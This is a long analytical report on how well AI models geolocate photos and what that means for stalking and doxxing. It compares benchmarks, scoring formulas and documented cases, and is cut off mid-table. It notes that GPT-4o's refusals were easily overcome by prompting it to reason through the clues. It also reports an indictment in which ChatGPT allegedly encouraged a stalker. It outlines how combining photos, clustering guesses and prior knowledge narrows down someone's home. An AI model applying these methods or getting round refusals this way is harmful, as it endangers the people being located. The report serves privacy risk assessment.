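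Other results also suggest that o3 was better at geolocation than its distance score indicates. It had the highest average accuracy of all 25 models at naming the city (41.3%) and the country (77.5%). Grainge and colleagues must have treated failures differently in these accuracy figures, since o4-mini could hardly have scored 72.0% for countries if every refusal counted as a wrong answer. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a separate test on 50 highly private selfies from the internet, in which o3 easily inferred locations and did far better than non-experts.

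A refusal protects the person in the photo, at least until the user rephrases the question or switches to GPT-4.1. But a low score caused by refusals doesn't show that the model was unable to find the place.

The two versions of Google's Gemma 3 tested have identical results in every column, including 0% on GPTGeoChat, which looks like a processing mistake. Grainge and colleagues write that the Gemma models consistently failed to produce direct predictions, yet their table gives both a failure rate of 0.0%. In *GeoLocSFT* (2025), the larger version placed 60% of another set of photos within 750 km of where they were taken, so it can produce usable coordinates. This matters because people can run Gemma on their own computers, and someone who trusted the table would conclude that it is useless for locating photos.

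### Whether models are poor at street-level images

Grainge and colleagues conclude that current models perform poorly on generic street-level images. Other tests suggest that much of the difficulty is specific to this collection of images.

According to *OpenStreetView-5M* (2024), which introduced the collection, all of its pictures come from Mapillary, where users upload their own street imagery. The pictures are hard to locate even for specialist programs. In the results listed in *Pinpoint* (2026), the collection's own baseline program named the right city for 5.9% of test pictures and the right country for 68.0%.

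Google Street View pictures seem to be much easier to place than OpenStreetView-5M pictures. In *GeoLocSFT*, the open-weight model Mistral Small 3.1 placed 19.6% of a Google Street View set within 200 km, but only 5.3% of the OpenStreetView-5M pictures. Scores also vary among Google Street View sets. Another open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, placed 27.3% of the same Google Street View set within 200 km. On a different set, in *GRE Suite* (2025), it placed 69.0% within 200 km and 14.6% within 1 km. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used Google Street View pictures from around the world and found that many general models had median errors below 300 km. In *GeoAgent* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, though the models could move around the scene. GPT-4.1's 11.6% is therefore weak evidence about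 street-level photos in general.

### Whether training data explains the gap

Grainge and colleagues suggest that the gap between the image sets comes from the models' training data rather than their design. They also say that the models recognise "people-centric environments" better than broader locations, and so are better suited to finding individuals than to helping after a disaster.

The first part is plausible. The web surely has more captioned photos of shopping streets than of gravel roads, and a model will learn more about whatever appears more often in its training data. But the study doesn't test this, since no two of its models differ only in their training data.

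A simpler explanation is that more of the GPTGeoChat photos contain text. Suppose GPT-4.1 places 70% of photos with text within 1 km, and 12% of photos without. It would then score 0.85 × 70 + 0.15 × 12 ≈ 61% on GPTGeoChat and 0.19 × 70 + 0.81 × 12 ≈ 23% on Im2GPS, which match its actual scores. The two rates were chosen to produce this match, so it isn't evidence for the explanation, but they are plausible enough that text alone could account for the whole gap between those datasets. Text can't account for every difference in scores, because the same rates predict 26.5% for Im2GPS3k, where GPT-4.1 scored 19.1%.

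The second part has less evidence. Mendes and colleagues selected photos for text, clues and resemblance to personal posts, and they don't report how many have people in them, so a high score on those photos can't show that models are especially good at locating people. An empty field is also hard to locate regardless of a model's training data.

The model's memory of photos from its training data could also have raised the 61%. Stock photos are often posted online with a description, and Mendes and colleagues report that GPT-4V sometimes gave a location the annotators had not asked for, perhaps because it had memorised where some of the photos were taken.

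Better evidence that training matters comes from ETHAN, a geolocation system that Privacy International also cites. In *Mission: Impossible*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) built ETHAN by giving a vision-language model extra training on Google Street View pictures and prompting it to consider road markings, plants, vehicles and buildings before guessing. ETHAN placed 28.1% of 2,000 street-view pictures within 1 km, but only 14.7% of 1,000 other outdoor photos. This reverses the pattern in Grainge and colleagues' study, as one would expect if models do best on the kind of picture they trained on. However, the street-view pictures may just have been easier, and the evidence would be stronger if Liu and colleagues had also tested the model on both groups before the extra training.

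### The ETHAN figures

Privacy International reports that ETHAN placed 29% of photos within 1 km and had an average error of 499 km. Both figures match the paper, which gives 28.7% and 499.3 km from a test on 20,000 photos that Liu and colleagues had kept out of the training data. But the report then misstates the first figure when it refers to missing by "71% of a 1km radius", which literally means a miss of 710 metres and would count as a success. In fact, about 71% of the guesses were more than 1 km from the true location, and some were thousands of kilometres away.

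The average error cannot be right if the other figures are. Liu and colleagues report that 28.7% of guesses fell within 1 km, 59.2% within 25 km, 91.4% within 200 km, 95.6% within 750 km and 99.3% within 2,500 km. Suppose that every guess was as bad as its band allows, and that the last 0.7% landed on the exact opposite side of the Earth, 20,015 km away. The average error in kilometres would be

0.287 × 1 + 0.305 × 25 + 0.322 × 200 + 0.042 × 750 + 0.037 × 2,500 + 0.007 × 20,015 ≈ 336

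The average could therefore be at most 336 km, so at least one of the published figures is wrong. Liu and colleagues also state that ETHAN beat the other systems on every measure, but their table lists an average error of 159.9 km for GPT-4o with one of its prompts. Privacy International's report would have been better without the 499 km figure.

The 29% came from a model with extra training. In the same test, GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot without that training, placed between 15.8% and 18.2% of photos within 1 km, depending on the prompt. Liu and colleagues describe the accuracy of general models as often low in absolute terms, and the privacy risk as emerging.

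As with GeoTrace, the wording of the prompt made a large difference. ETHAN's trained model placed 11.5% of the 2,000 street-view pictures within 1 km when asked only for the location, 20.3% when the prompt included a few examples, and 28.1% with the full step-by-step prompt. Grainge and colleagues used a single prompt, so their results may also understate what some of the 25 models could do.

ETHAN was published in 2025, but its first version, *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), appeared in August 2024, a year before Grainge and colleagues' study and 18 months before Privacy International's report.

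## Whether newer models can locate any photo

The models behind Privacy International's 61% figure were all available by mid-2025. Newer models are much better at finding the right part of the world, but they still can't locate "any given photo", as Privacy International put it. In one recent test of 6,000 photos, the best model came within 1 km of the true location for fewer than a quarter of them, even though the testers had already removed photos they judged impossible to locate.

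### Six thousand Flickr photos

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) describes the test and also covers tracing people through their accounts and posts. Anthropic selected 6,000 precisely geotagged pictures from across the continents from YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr pictures. The models didn't see the geotags and had to work from their own knowledge, without image search or any other tool.

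| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had practically the same median error as Anthropic's Sonnet 5. But it came within 1 km of the correct location 1.7 times as often as Sonnet 5, and almost as often as Opus 5. Someone hiding from a violent former partner therefore has nearly as much to fear from Kimi K3 as from Opus 5.

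Between Opus 5 and Mythos Preview, the median error fell by 80%, but the share of guesses within 1 km rose by less than six percentage points. Much of the progress therefore came from guesses that used to be far off and are now in roughly the right area. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better vision and better knowledge of the world. One photo showed a pub called the Stags Head, which Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both associated it with a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, and Opus, after some confusion, answered Melbourne, Australia.

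Before the test, Anthropic removed images that it considered impossible to geolocate, such as vector art and macro shots (extreme close-ups). This is reasonable for comparing models, because an image that all five fail to locate doesn't help distinguish them. But people post close-ups, and "any given photo" includes them. If the filter removed a fifth of the images, for example, 23.7% of the remaining images would be only about 19% of the original set.

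YFCC100M has been public for about a decade, so the models may have been trained on some of these photos. To check for this, Anthropic ran a second test with photos from after the models' knowledge cutoff and found a similar distribution of results. This suggests the models weren't mostly relying on memorized photos, but Anthropic doesn't give the scores, so outsiders can't see how similar the results were.

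### Photos that had never been online

Using unpublished photos avoids the problem. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues ran such a test on nine models in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, and say these tests are still rare. Postma and Ramalho ran another for Bellingcat in October 2026 to examine Anthropic's claims. They used 52 photos that had never appeared on the internet and were harder than those in their earlier tests, and asked for a single pair of coordinates. They tested models from the Claude, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT, Mistral and Kimi families, as well as GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and GeoCLIP, an older specialist program.

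Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within 1 km, and the leaders placed more than half within 25 km. Ten out of 52 is 19%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 32%, which fits comfortably with Anthropic's figures. The agreement is worth something, since Bellingcat doesn't sell models and supplied its own pictures. Postma and Ramalho conclude that no model came close to perfect at finding the exact spot and that human investigators remain necessary. (They are human investigators, but the numbers support them.)

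Few models failed to answer. GeoSeer's fast version rejected four photos as unsuitable for geolocation, and Mistral Large 4 rejected one for lack of information. Judging by the reasons they gave, neither did so to protect anyone's privacy. Kimi K2.6 gave no coordinates for one photo, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on another. In the study by Grainge and colleagues, by contrast, o4-mini gave no usable answer in 61% of cases, largely because it refused.

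Postma and Ramalho describe the improvement since 2025 as marked. It is hard to quantify because the earlier rounds used different photos and scored answers from 0 to 10, but one example gives some idea of it. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's August 2025 round, describes a photo of a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Only one of the 24 models, Google's AI Mode, found the town. Most older models had at least named the right country, but GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 Thinking, then new, placed the beach in France, so progress was not steady even within one company's products.

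### Scoring a near miss

Bellingcat ranked the models by two scores. One comes from GeoGuessr, which awards up to 5,000 points for a guess. Haas and colleagues at Stanford, who built PIGEON, worked out the game's formula from its behaviour, with d as the error in kilometres:

score = 5000 · exp(−d / 1492.7)

| Error | GeoGuessr score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 km | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 4,983 |
| 50 km | 4,835 |
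| 500 km | 3,577 |
| 5,000 km | 175 |

A player who cuts an error from 500 km to 50 km gains 1,258 points, but one who cuts it from 5 km to 500 m gains only 15. This scoring suits a game in which finding the right country is already an achievement, but an investigator who is off by 5 km has not located the photo.

Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, which runs from 0 to 100. Leaving aside the cut-offs at either end, a score of this kind has the form

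score = A − B · log₁₀(d)

where A and B are constants. Dividing the error by ten always adds B points, whether the guess moves from 500 km to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 m.

The choice between the two can change which tool looks best. In 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), fact-checkers at the Shanghai news outlet, known in English as The Paper, tried six tools on ten photos from their colleagues' phones, each from a different country. The median error was 0.39 km for the free version of ChatGPT and 0.63 km for Geo-Sleuth, an open-source tool. Each placed six photos within 1 km. But the fact-checkers ranked the tools with GeoGuessr's formula, which put GeoSeer first and the Chinese chatbot Doubao second because their results, though less precise, were more consistent across the ten photos.

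ChatGPT's median error is almost a hundred times smaller than Mythos Preview's in Anthropic's test, but this doesn't make it a hundred times better. ChatGPT could search the web, and it cited a government decree mentioning the pier to support its answer for a Chilean harbour. It also placed only seven photos within 25 km, so if two of its six closest guesses had been far off, its median error would have been more than 13 km. The fact-checkers warn that ten photos and a single run can't settle which tool is best.

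A logarithmic score also has a weakness, because it is still an average. Of the two invented models in the first part of this report, A has errors from 100 m to 6,000 km and B has errors from 2 km to 9 km. B scores higher under GeoGuessr's formula, by 4,984 points to 3,763, and also does better on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to comparing geometric means (4.2 km against 18.5 km). But only A ever gets within 1 km, which matters more for privacy than either score.

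### Superhuman compared with whom

Anthropic believes the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". It did not test people on its 6,000 photos, so it used human results from Haas and colleagues, who had analysed 458 GeoGuessr duels. Jay and colleagues set a very different benchmark in 2025 by testing eight volunteers, themselves included, who had little or no experience of GeoGuessr.

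| People | What they saw | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | Street View, free to look around and move | 151 km |
| Master Division | Same | 174 km |
| Gold Division | Same | 1,714 km |
| Eight volunteers | Full Street View panorama | 2,078 km |
| Eight volunteers | Single Street View image | 3,624 km |

(Jay and colleagues give the last figure in a chart. A table in the same paper has 3,737 km.)

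Mythos Preview, with a median error of 37 km, beats everyone in this comparison. Sonnet 5, at 384 km, is clearly worse than a Champion or a Master, but its error is about a ninth of that of the volunteers who saw one image. Whether Sonnet 5 counts as superhuman therefore depends entirely on which humans it is compared with. Jay and colleagues had already used the word "superhuman" in February 2025, because GPT-4o reached a median of 140 km after looking around a Street View scene, beating the Champions' 151 km. It is a little odd that models were still described as only "approaching" this level 19 months later.

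A more basic problem with the comparison is that the people and Anthropic's models did different tasks. Anthropic points out that the players had an advantage because they could look around. The volunteers' median error was over 40% lower with a full panorama than with a single image, though the two sets of scenes were not identical. A Champion restricted to one picture would probably do worse than 151 km. On the other hand, Flickr photos may be easier to place than Street View scenes, because people photograph things they find worth photographing, while Google's cars photograph whatever is beside the road. Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so the gap between 37 km and 151 km doesn't measure how far ahead the model is.

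Talreja and colleagues had people and models locate scenes from the same collection, though their models were older. The world champion, Radu Casapu, named the right country more often than any model, but one of the other two experts scored 90.0%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 91.2%. Even this comparison isn't exact, because the models were tested on all 500 scenes, while the experts' percentages appear to be based on the 150 that all three of them saw, since they match whole numbers of correct answers out of 150. In July 2026 Casapu told Georgia Tech that perhaps only a handful of players could still beat some of the top models. His statement is fairly persuasive about GeoGuessr because, as world champion, he has the most to lose by saying so.

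But GeoGuessr champions matter less for privacy than other people who might try to locate a photo. A stalker is more likely to resemble the eight volunteers, and even a mediocre model would greatly improve that person's guesses. A professional investigator has maps, satellite images and perhaps several days, none of which the players had. Someone who grew up on the street in the photo may do better than any model or champion.

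People are also poor judges of which photos are easy for a model to locate. The Paper's fact-checkers rated the difficulty of their ten photos beforehand, from 1 to 10. The tools did best on a Spanish picture rated 5, which all six placed within 1 km. The picture rated easiest, with a legible bus stop sign and a Los Angeles landmark, ranked seventh, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. Jay and colleagues found a similar mismatch on a larger scale, with a correlation of just 0.196 between human errors and GPT-4o's. The couple in Lisbon could therefore remove every picture that looks easy to place and still leave up the one that is easiest for a model.

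### McAfee's 91%

McAfee's *AI Can Find Your Location 91% of the Time* (2026) reports a much higher figure. In its test, the free model Qwen3 VL 30B named the right city and country for 91% of travel photos, and Gemma 3 27B did so for 87%. McAfee ran both models on its own computers, using a standard prompt and 21,236 pictures from public image sets. In early July 2026, Clubic reported the result in French under the headline *90% du temps, une photo de vacances suffit à trahir votre position* ("90% of the time, a holiday photo is enough to betray your position").

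Most people would understand a position to be more precise than a city. The municipality of Lisbon, for example, covers about 100 square kilometres, over 30 times the area of a circle with a 1 km radius, and has more than half a million inhabitants.

The photos were probably easy as well. McAfee lists famous landmarks and popular destinations among what its models recognised best, and a reviewer had to decide whether Vatican City should count as Rome. On the Street View scenes of Talreja and colleagues, smaller models from the same two families named even the country correctly for only 64%. Model size explains some of that difference, but surely not all of it.

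McAfee also had 102 pictures from staff volunteers that had never been public. These would have made a more informative test, but McAfee gives no score for them. It also promises a figure for naming the country alone, but says only that the country was "almost always correct". In one example, Claude correctly placed a close-up of tulips in the Keukenhof gardens in the Netherlands. Claude may have recognised something about the planting, but many people would also guess Keukenhof if they knew only that a tourist had photographed some tulips.

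McAfee advertises several of its security products alongside these results, so it benefits if readers are alarmed. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and McAfee acknowledges that results varied with the type of image, the density of landmarks and the region. A fair reading is that free software on a private computer, which no AI provider can monitor, can usually name the city in a recognisable holiday photo. That is enough for the fraud McAfee warns about, such as a fake bank alert about a payment in the city where the victim is on holiday.

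### Software built for the purpose

Privacy International's report also claims that general models are often better at geolocation than purpose-built software. This was fair for older programs such as GeoCLIP, but it became more doubtful in June 2026, when Nika Chuzhoy, Brian Hu and colleagues published *Pinpoint*, which describes a purpose-built system with no language model.

Pinpoint first compares a photo with an index of about 4 million geotagged Flickr pictures, using visual likeness, a learned likeness that takes geography into account, and how well the photo matches each set of coordinates. This produces a shortlist of about a dozen places. A second network then scores each place again, using nearby street-level images as extra evidence. On YFCC4k, a set of more everyday Flickr photos, this second step raised the share of photos located within 1 km from 9.1% to 33.0%.

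On Im2GPS3k, Pinpoint placed 20.5% of photos within 1 km, slightly more than the 19.1% that Grainge and colleagues reported for GPT-4.1. The gap was far wider on street-level images from OpenStreetView-5M, where Pinpoint placed 35.6% of its test pictures within 25 km, while GPT-4.1 placed only 11.6% of a sample within 100 km. Pinpoint had the advantage of training on that collection, although every test picture was taken at least 1 km from any training picture.

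The YFCC4k result deserves some suspicion. Of the photos that Pinpoint placed within 25 km, about three quarters were also within 1 km, compared with 43% on Im2GPS3k. YFCC4k and Pinpoint's index come from the same Flickr collection, so the index may contain other shots from the same person's afternoon out. Finding one of those would be a real hit, but it wouldn't help with a stranger's new photo from a street that nobody has uploaded. *Pinpoint* itself warns that these old benchmarks may not show how well a system copes with unseen data. (GeoSeer advertises 67% within 1 km on Im2GPS3k, more than three times Pinpoint's share, but doesn't publish its method in detail. For the same reason, that figure says little about new photos.)

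A fair test would compare Pinpoint with the newest general models on the same unpublished photos. Until someone runs one, Privacy International's claim holds for the specialist programs of a few years ago but is unproven for Pinpoint, the best current one. General models are still the greater concern for most people, because anyone with a chatbot account can use one. Chuzhoy and colleagues released Pinpoint's code but withheld the trained model, citing the risk of surveillance, stalking and doxxing.

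### Speed

*Pinpoint* also gives processing times, which Privacy International's report lacks. Once the index was ready, the system needed 0.098 seconds per photo on a gaming graphics card. At that rate it could process an account with 1,000 photos in under two minutes and a million photos in 27 hours. GeoRanker, an earlier system that uses a language model to choose between candidates, took 288 seconds per photo for that step alone. "Striking speed" therefore describes only some systems.

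The evidence for chatbots is less rigorous. Postma and Ramalho write that the best models narrowed down locations faster than a human could "under specific conditions". In Bellingcat's August 2025 round of tests, GPT-5 answered faster than its predecessors but was less accurate.

### Indoor scenes, neglected regions and video

Most of the evidence is about outdoor photos. Anthropic limits its claim to them, and the chart for its test, Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, labels the pictures "ground-level photos". McAfee found that accuracy was lower for hotel rooms, generic beaches and rural roads, but doesn't say by how much. Indoor photos are probably harder to locate because models have few public pictures of home interiors to learn from. *Pinpoint* adds that photos taken inside and outside the same building can look entirely different to a model. Posting only indoor photos may therefore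 offer some protection, though less if a window is in the picture.

Accuracy also varies by region. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) identified geographic bias as a neglected question, and two months later *Where on Earth?* reported that models scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. The Flickr photos used in many tests come disproportionately from English-speaking and densely populated places, so a worldwide average probably overstates accuracy elsewhere. Anthropic's selection by continent should have reduced this problem, but every continent has areas that are underrepresented.

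Claims about video have run ahead of published measurements. The claim in O'Malley (2026), *AI can now geolocate almost any video*, is the headline of a newsletter that rounds up interesting links, not a test result. All the accuracy figures above come from still images, but there is indirect evidence that video should be easier. When Jay and colleagues let GPT-4o request more views from the same spot, its median error fell from 226 km to 140 km after five guesses. A video of someone walking down a street offers many such views, and the sound may include speech or a station announcement. However, motion blur and heavy compression make video harder to locate.

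### Whether models know when they are wrong

A model that misses three quarters of the time would be much more dangerous if it could tell which quarter it had right. The user could discard the doubtful answers and act on the rest. Researchers test this by comparing a model's confidence with its results. They sort the answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

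Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of the group's answers that are correct, and conf_b is its average confidence. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 80 of them right, the error is 0.10.

In *TimeSpot* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error of four models, 0.021 for naming the continent and 0.054 for the country. Llama 3.2 90B had the highest, 0.098 and 0.142. All four were systematically overconfident, and all were less reliable about countries than about continents. *TimeSpot* doesn't measure error for streets, but if the trend continues, the models' confidence will be least reliable at that level, where a mistake could send someone to the wrong address.

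Users can also mislead a model. Someone looking for a particular person often knows roughly where they live, and *GeoContext* (2026) tested how models handle such hints by giving them a reference point at varying distances from the true location. Claude Opus 5 came within 1 km, with an answer more specific than a city, in 52.6% of cases. It managed 18.0% in Anthropic's test without hints, but that test used different photos, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the hints.

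The models also repeated the hint instead of locating the photo. The two most accurate models named the reference point in 12.2% and 19.2% of their answers, and the small open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 42.3%. *GeoContext* identifies another failure, in which a model confirms a false claim about where a photo was taken. If someone uploads the picture of the couple in Lisbon and asks whether it shows Porto, the model may say yes.

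## Stalking, doxxing and the tracking of individuals

Privacy International's argument about stalking runs roughly as follows:

- People share photos without meaning to disclose where they were.
- A vision-language model can infer the place.
- Whoever uses the model needs no expertise and no access to the victim's phone.
- Stalkers and abusers therefore gain a new means of finding people.

The conclusion is plausible, but it needs one more assumption, namely that photos give stalkers something they couldn't get more easily in another way.

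People sometimes disclose their location by accident. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a selfie that shows off a new haircut but also reveals a house number. Many people name the restaurant or resort in the caption, and a stalker doesn't need an AI model to find them in those cases. The risk also depends on who can see the picture. A stranger can't view photos on a private account, but a former partner may still be an approved follower or may know someone who is.

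### Photos of people and their homes

Most accuracy tests use photos of arbitrary places. Luo and colleagues wanted photos like those a stalker would look for, so they took 500 with iPhones in six Californian cities. Some show an identifiable person away from home, some show a home with nobody identifiable, and some show both a home and an identifiable person. A further group contains reflections in car bodies and glass. In 2019, a stalker used a similar clue, without a chatbot, to locate the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka from a reflection in her eyes.

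They tested 13 models and 268 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The people could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of geolocation. A guess counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 m) of the true location, the distance in California's legal definition of precise geolocation. A circle of that radius covers almost exactly one square kilometre. These are some of the results for a single guess per photo:

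| | Answered | Median error | Within 564 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was about three times as likely as an untrained person to guess close enough to a photo's true location. With three guesses per photo, GPT-5 did best, at 22.0%. These models are now old, so the figures describe 2025. They support the claim that a stalker needs no expertise, at least with the better models, though the open-weight Llama did only slightly better than untrained people.

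GPT-4o's median looks superb because it covers only the photos the model answered, while its result in the last column looks mediocre because the rest count as misses. It answered about one photo in eight and placed nearly half of those within 564 m, presumably because it answered mainly when the place was obvious. Its reluctance to answer was easy to overcome. When Luo and colleagues asked it to reason through the clues first, it answered 74% of the photos it had left unanswered and placed 11.6% of them precisely.

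The models did worst on the most sensitive photos. Averaged across models, the share of precise guesses was about 11 percentage points lower for photos of a home than for photos of a person away from home, and almost three points lower still when an identifiable person was at the home. For reflections, the share was only 3.5%. Luo and colleagues take the steady decline as evidence that they labelled their risk levels well. The decline is also mildly good news, because precise guesses would do the most harm on the most sensitive photos.

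Even so, the photos may have been easier to locate than the ones people actually post. Luo and colleagues deliberately included house numbers, licence plates and other identifiable features, and took some from a passing car, which is not how people photograph their own homes. They left out private interiors, where people take many selfies, for legal and ethical reasons.

They also propose a single score for how much a model gives away. Without a factor of 100 that they add for readability, it is

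G = H(R) + v · log₂( A / (π · d₅₀ · d̄) )

Here v is the share of photos the model answers, A is the Earth's land area (148 million km²), and d₅₀ and d̄ are the median and mean errors in kilometres. H(R) adds at most one bit for whether the model answers. Each bit halves the area left to search. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 17.0 bits and the non-experts 13.1, so the model leaves an area roughly 15 times smaller than the non-experts do.

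But the formula uses the true error, which only the researchers know. A stalker who receives a guess doesn't know whether to search the next street or the next county. So G is better read as an upper limit on what a stalker learns from a typical answer.

### Documented cases and analogies

The closest documented case involves GeoSpy, a geolocation tool made by Graylark Technologies of Boston. According to 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use*, members of the public used it for months, and some asked for help with stalking specific women. The company's founder pushed back aggressively, and GeoSpy closed public access after 404 Media contacted him. PetaPixel's *GeoSpy is an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (2025) adds that Graylark says it built the tool for government agencies and police. (The tool, now called Raven, can match an indoor photo to a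 specific Airbnb or Zillow property, according to Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*.)

There is direct evidence that people have wanted to use AI photo geolocation for stalking, but the reports don't show that any of them found the woman they were looking for.

AI has also been involved in stalking cases in ways other than geolocation. AI Incident Database's *Stalking victims* lists a Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty in March 2026 after stalking and threatening 11 women. According to the indictment, quoted in Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*, he said that ChatGPT had told him to keep messaging women. One victim had to leave her home. He already knew the Pilates studio where she worked, so he did not need a photo to find her.

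The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a man in Florida who allegedly told ChatGPT which gym his former girlfriend used. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* covers a man accused of building a chatbot in the likeness of a professor that gave users her real home address. This is doxxing, or publishing private information about someone without consent, but the man must have had the address before he gave it to the chatbot.

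Two arrests in August 2026 are closer to the danger Privacy International describes, because neither man knew the woman he allegedly pursued. Komando (2026), in *On social media, he saw a woman he'd never met*, reports that police arrested one man in Kent, Washington, and the other in Batavia, Illinois. Police say the Illinois suspect saw his target on social media and then researched the address. Komando doesn't report that either man used AI to locate a photo, and points instead to people-search sites, which sell a person's address for as little as $0.95. The article is sponsored by a company that removes people from such sites, and two arrests are too few to show the trend claimed in its headline. The price is still a serious problem for the argument about AI, because a stalker who knows an American woman's name may be able to buy her address for less than the cost of running a few dozen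 photos through a model.

There may well be cases that nobody has noticed. Geolocating a photo leaves no trace on the victim's phone, and the victim may never learn how the stalker found their home. Any record is in the stalker's chat history, which police would have to think to check. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that the practice is rare.

The misuse of other technologies is better documented. Stalkers have hidden Apple's AirTags, small tags for finding lost keys, in bags and cars. Abusive partners have used GPS trackers. Police and criminal gangs have set up fake profiles on dating apps to lure gay men to meetings. These cases are good evidence that people will misuse a convenient way of finding someone, but they are not direct evidence that people have misused AI geolocation.

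Cases involving trackers and dating-app entrapment are much weaker evidence about photos. A tracker repeatedly shows where its target is now, while a photo shows at most where someone once was. Dating-app entrapment works by persuading the victim to turn up. But a tracker requires physical access to a bag or car, and the victim might find it. Locating someone from a photo requires neither access nor deception, so it is most useful to someone who has lost all contact with the victim.

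Shi and colleagues cite an official estimate that 2.7 million US residents aged 16 or over were stalked with technology in 2019. The estimate includes unwanted calls and messages and predates chatbots that accept photos, so it doesn't measure how much photo geolocation adds to the problem.

### Ten photos instead of one

People rarely post a single photo. Separately harmless pieces of data can reveal something private once somebody combines them, which privacy researchers call the mosaic effect. For photos, the simplest version is a matter of repeated chances. If each photo has an independent probability p of landing within 1 km, the chance of at least one hit in n photos is

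1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each photo independently has a 23.7% chance of being located, the best result in Anthropic's test of Flickr photos, the chance that at least one of ten photos is located is 1 − 0.763¹⁰, or about 93%. The chance is 56% with three photos and more than 99% with twenty. On this calculation, almost everyone with an active account would have at least one photo located.

The 93% is too high for most purposes, because one person's photos aren't independent. Some people post street scenes full of shop signs, and others post their cat on a plain carpet. Suppose each photo has a 42.4% chance of a hit for half of all people and a 5% chance for the other half, which keeps the average at 23.7%. After ten photos, the chance of at least one hit is 99.6% for the first group and 40% for the second, or 70% overall. These rates are invented, but any such difference between people lowers the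 overall figure if the average stays the same.

One photo can contain clues to where another was taken, and ten separate guesses don't use those clues. Weyand and colleagues' album results were an early sign that using photos together can help. A stalker could upload all the photos from an account at once and ask where its owner lives, which is a different task from placing ten unrelated pictures.

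A larger difficulty is that the stalker doesn't know which guesses are right. Of ten guesses from ten photos, only 2.4 on average are hits. The stalker can look for clusters, since two guesses that land close together are more likely to be right than two on different continents. A neighbourhood that keeps coming up is probably where the person lives or works.

A cluster needs at least two hits in the same area, though, and many photos show holidays and days out. Say that four of the ten show the person's own neighbourhood. With the same 23.7% and independent chances, the probability of two or more hits among those four is

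1 − 0.763⁴ − 4 · 0.237 · 0.763³ ≈ 0.24

The figure falls from 93% to 24% when the aim is to find where somebody lives rather than somewhere they have been. Wrong guesses can also cluster. A model with low confidence may default to the centre of the nearest big city, and five such guesses would look like strong agreement.

Other information can narrow down the location as a cluster does, which gives a former partner a big advantage. Luo and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both assume an attacker who has only the picture. A former partner may know that the victim moved to be near a sister in Leeds, and can rule out every guess that isn't near Leeds. An attacker with a promising guess and enough patience, which stalkers tend to have, can also compare the photo with street-level imagery of the area.

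### Linking accounts and reading posts

People post more than photos. In September 2026, Anthropic tested two other skills in the same work that produced the 23.7% figure.

Anthropic tested whether models could work out which accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook belonged to the same person. This matters for photos because a picture on an anonymous account may reveal someone's neighbourhood, and a second account their name. A model wrote the posts for the 200 tasks, which were set in fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Mythos Preview came closest to the best achievable score at every level of difficulty. The open-weight Kimi K3 kept up on easy and medium tasks but fell behind when the data was noisier and the fictional people took more care to hide.

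The median task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours to read and longer to analyse. Mythos Preview completed its full assessment in about 11 minutes. The speed result is probably more reliable than the scores, because Anthropic concedes that the invented posts were repetitive and unnatural. The scenario also resembles a state watching a protest movement more than a man looking for a woman who has left him.

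The other test used real people's tweets, taken from a public collection of geotagged posts from 2010. Anthropic asked six models to locate the homes of 1,697 users from a week of their posts, with the geotags hidden and a restricted search tool available. "Home" meant the centre of the small cluster of points from which a user sent the largest share of messages, so for some users it may have been an office or a college. To check whether the models had memorised the collection, Anthropic also gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and the models couldn't locate any of them.

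At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km. Anthropic sorted them by how they had given themselves away:

| How the model found them | Users | Share of all 1,697 |
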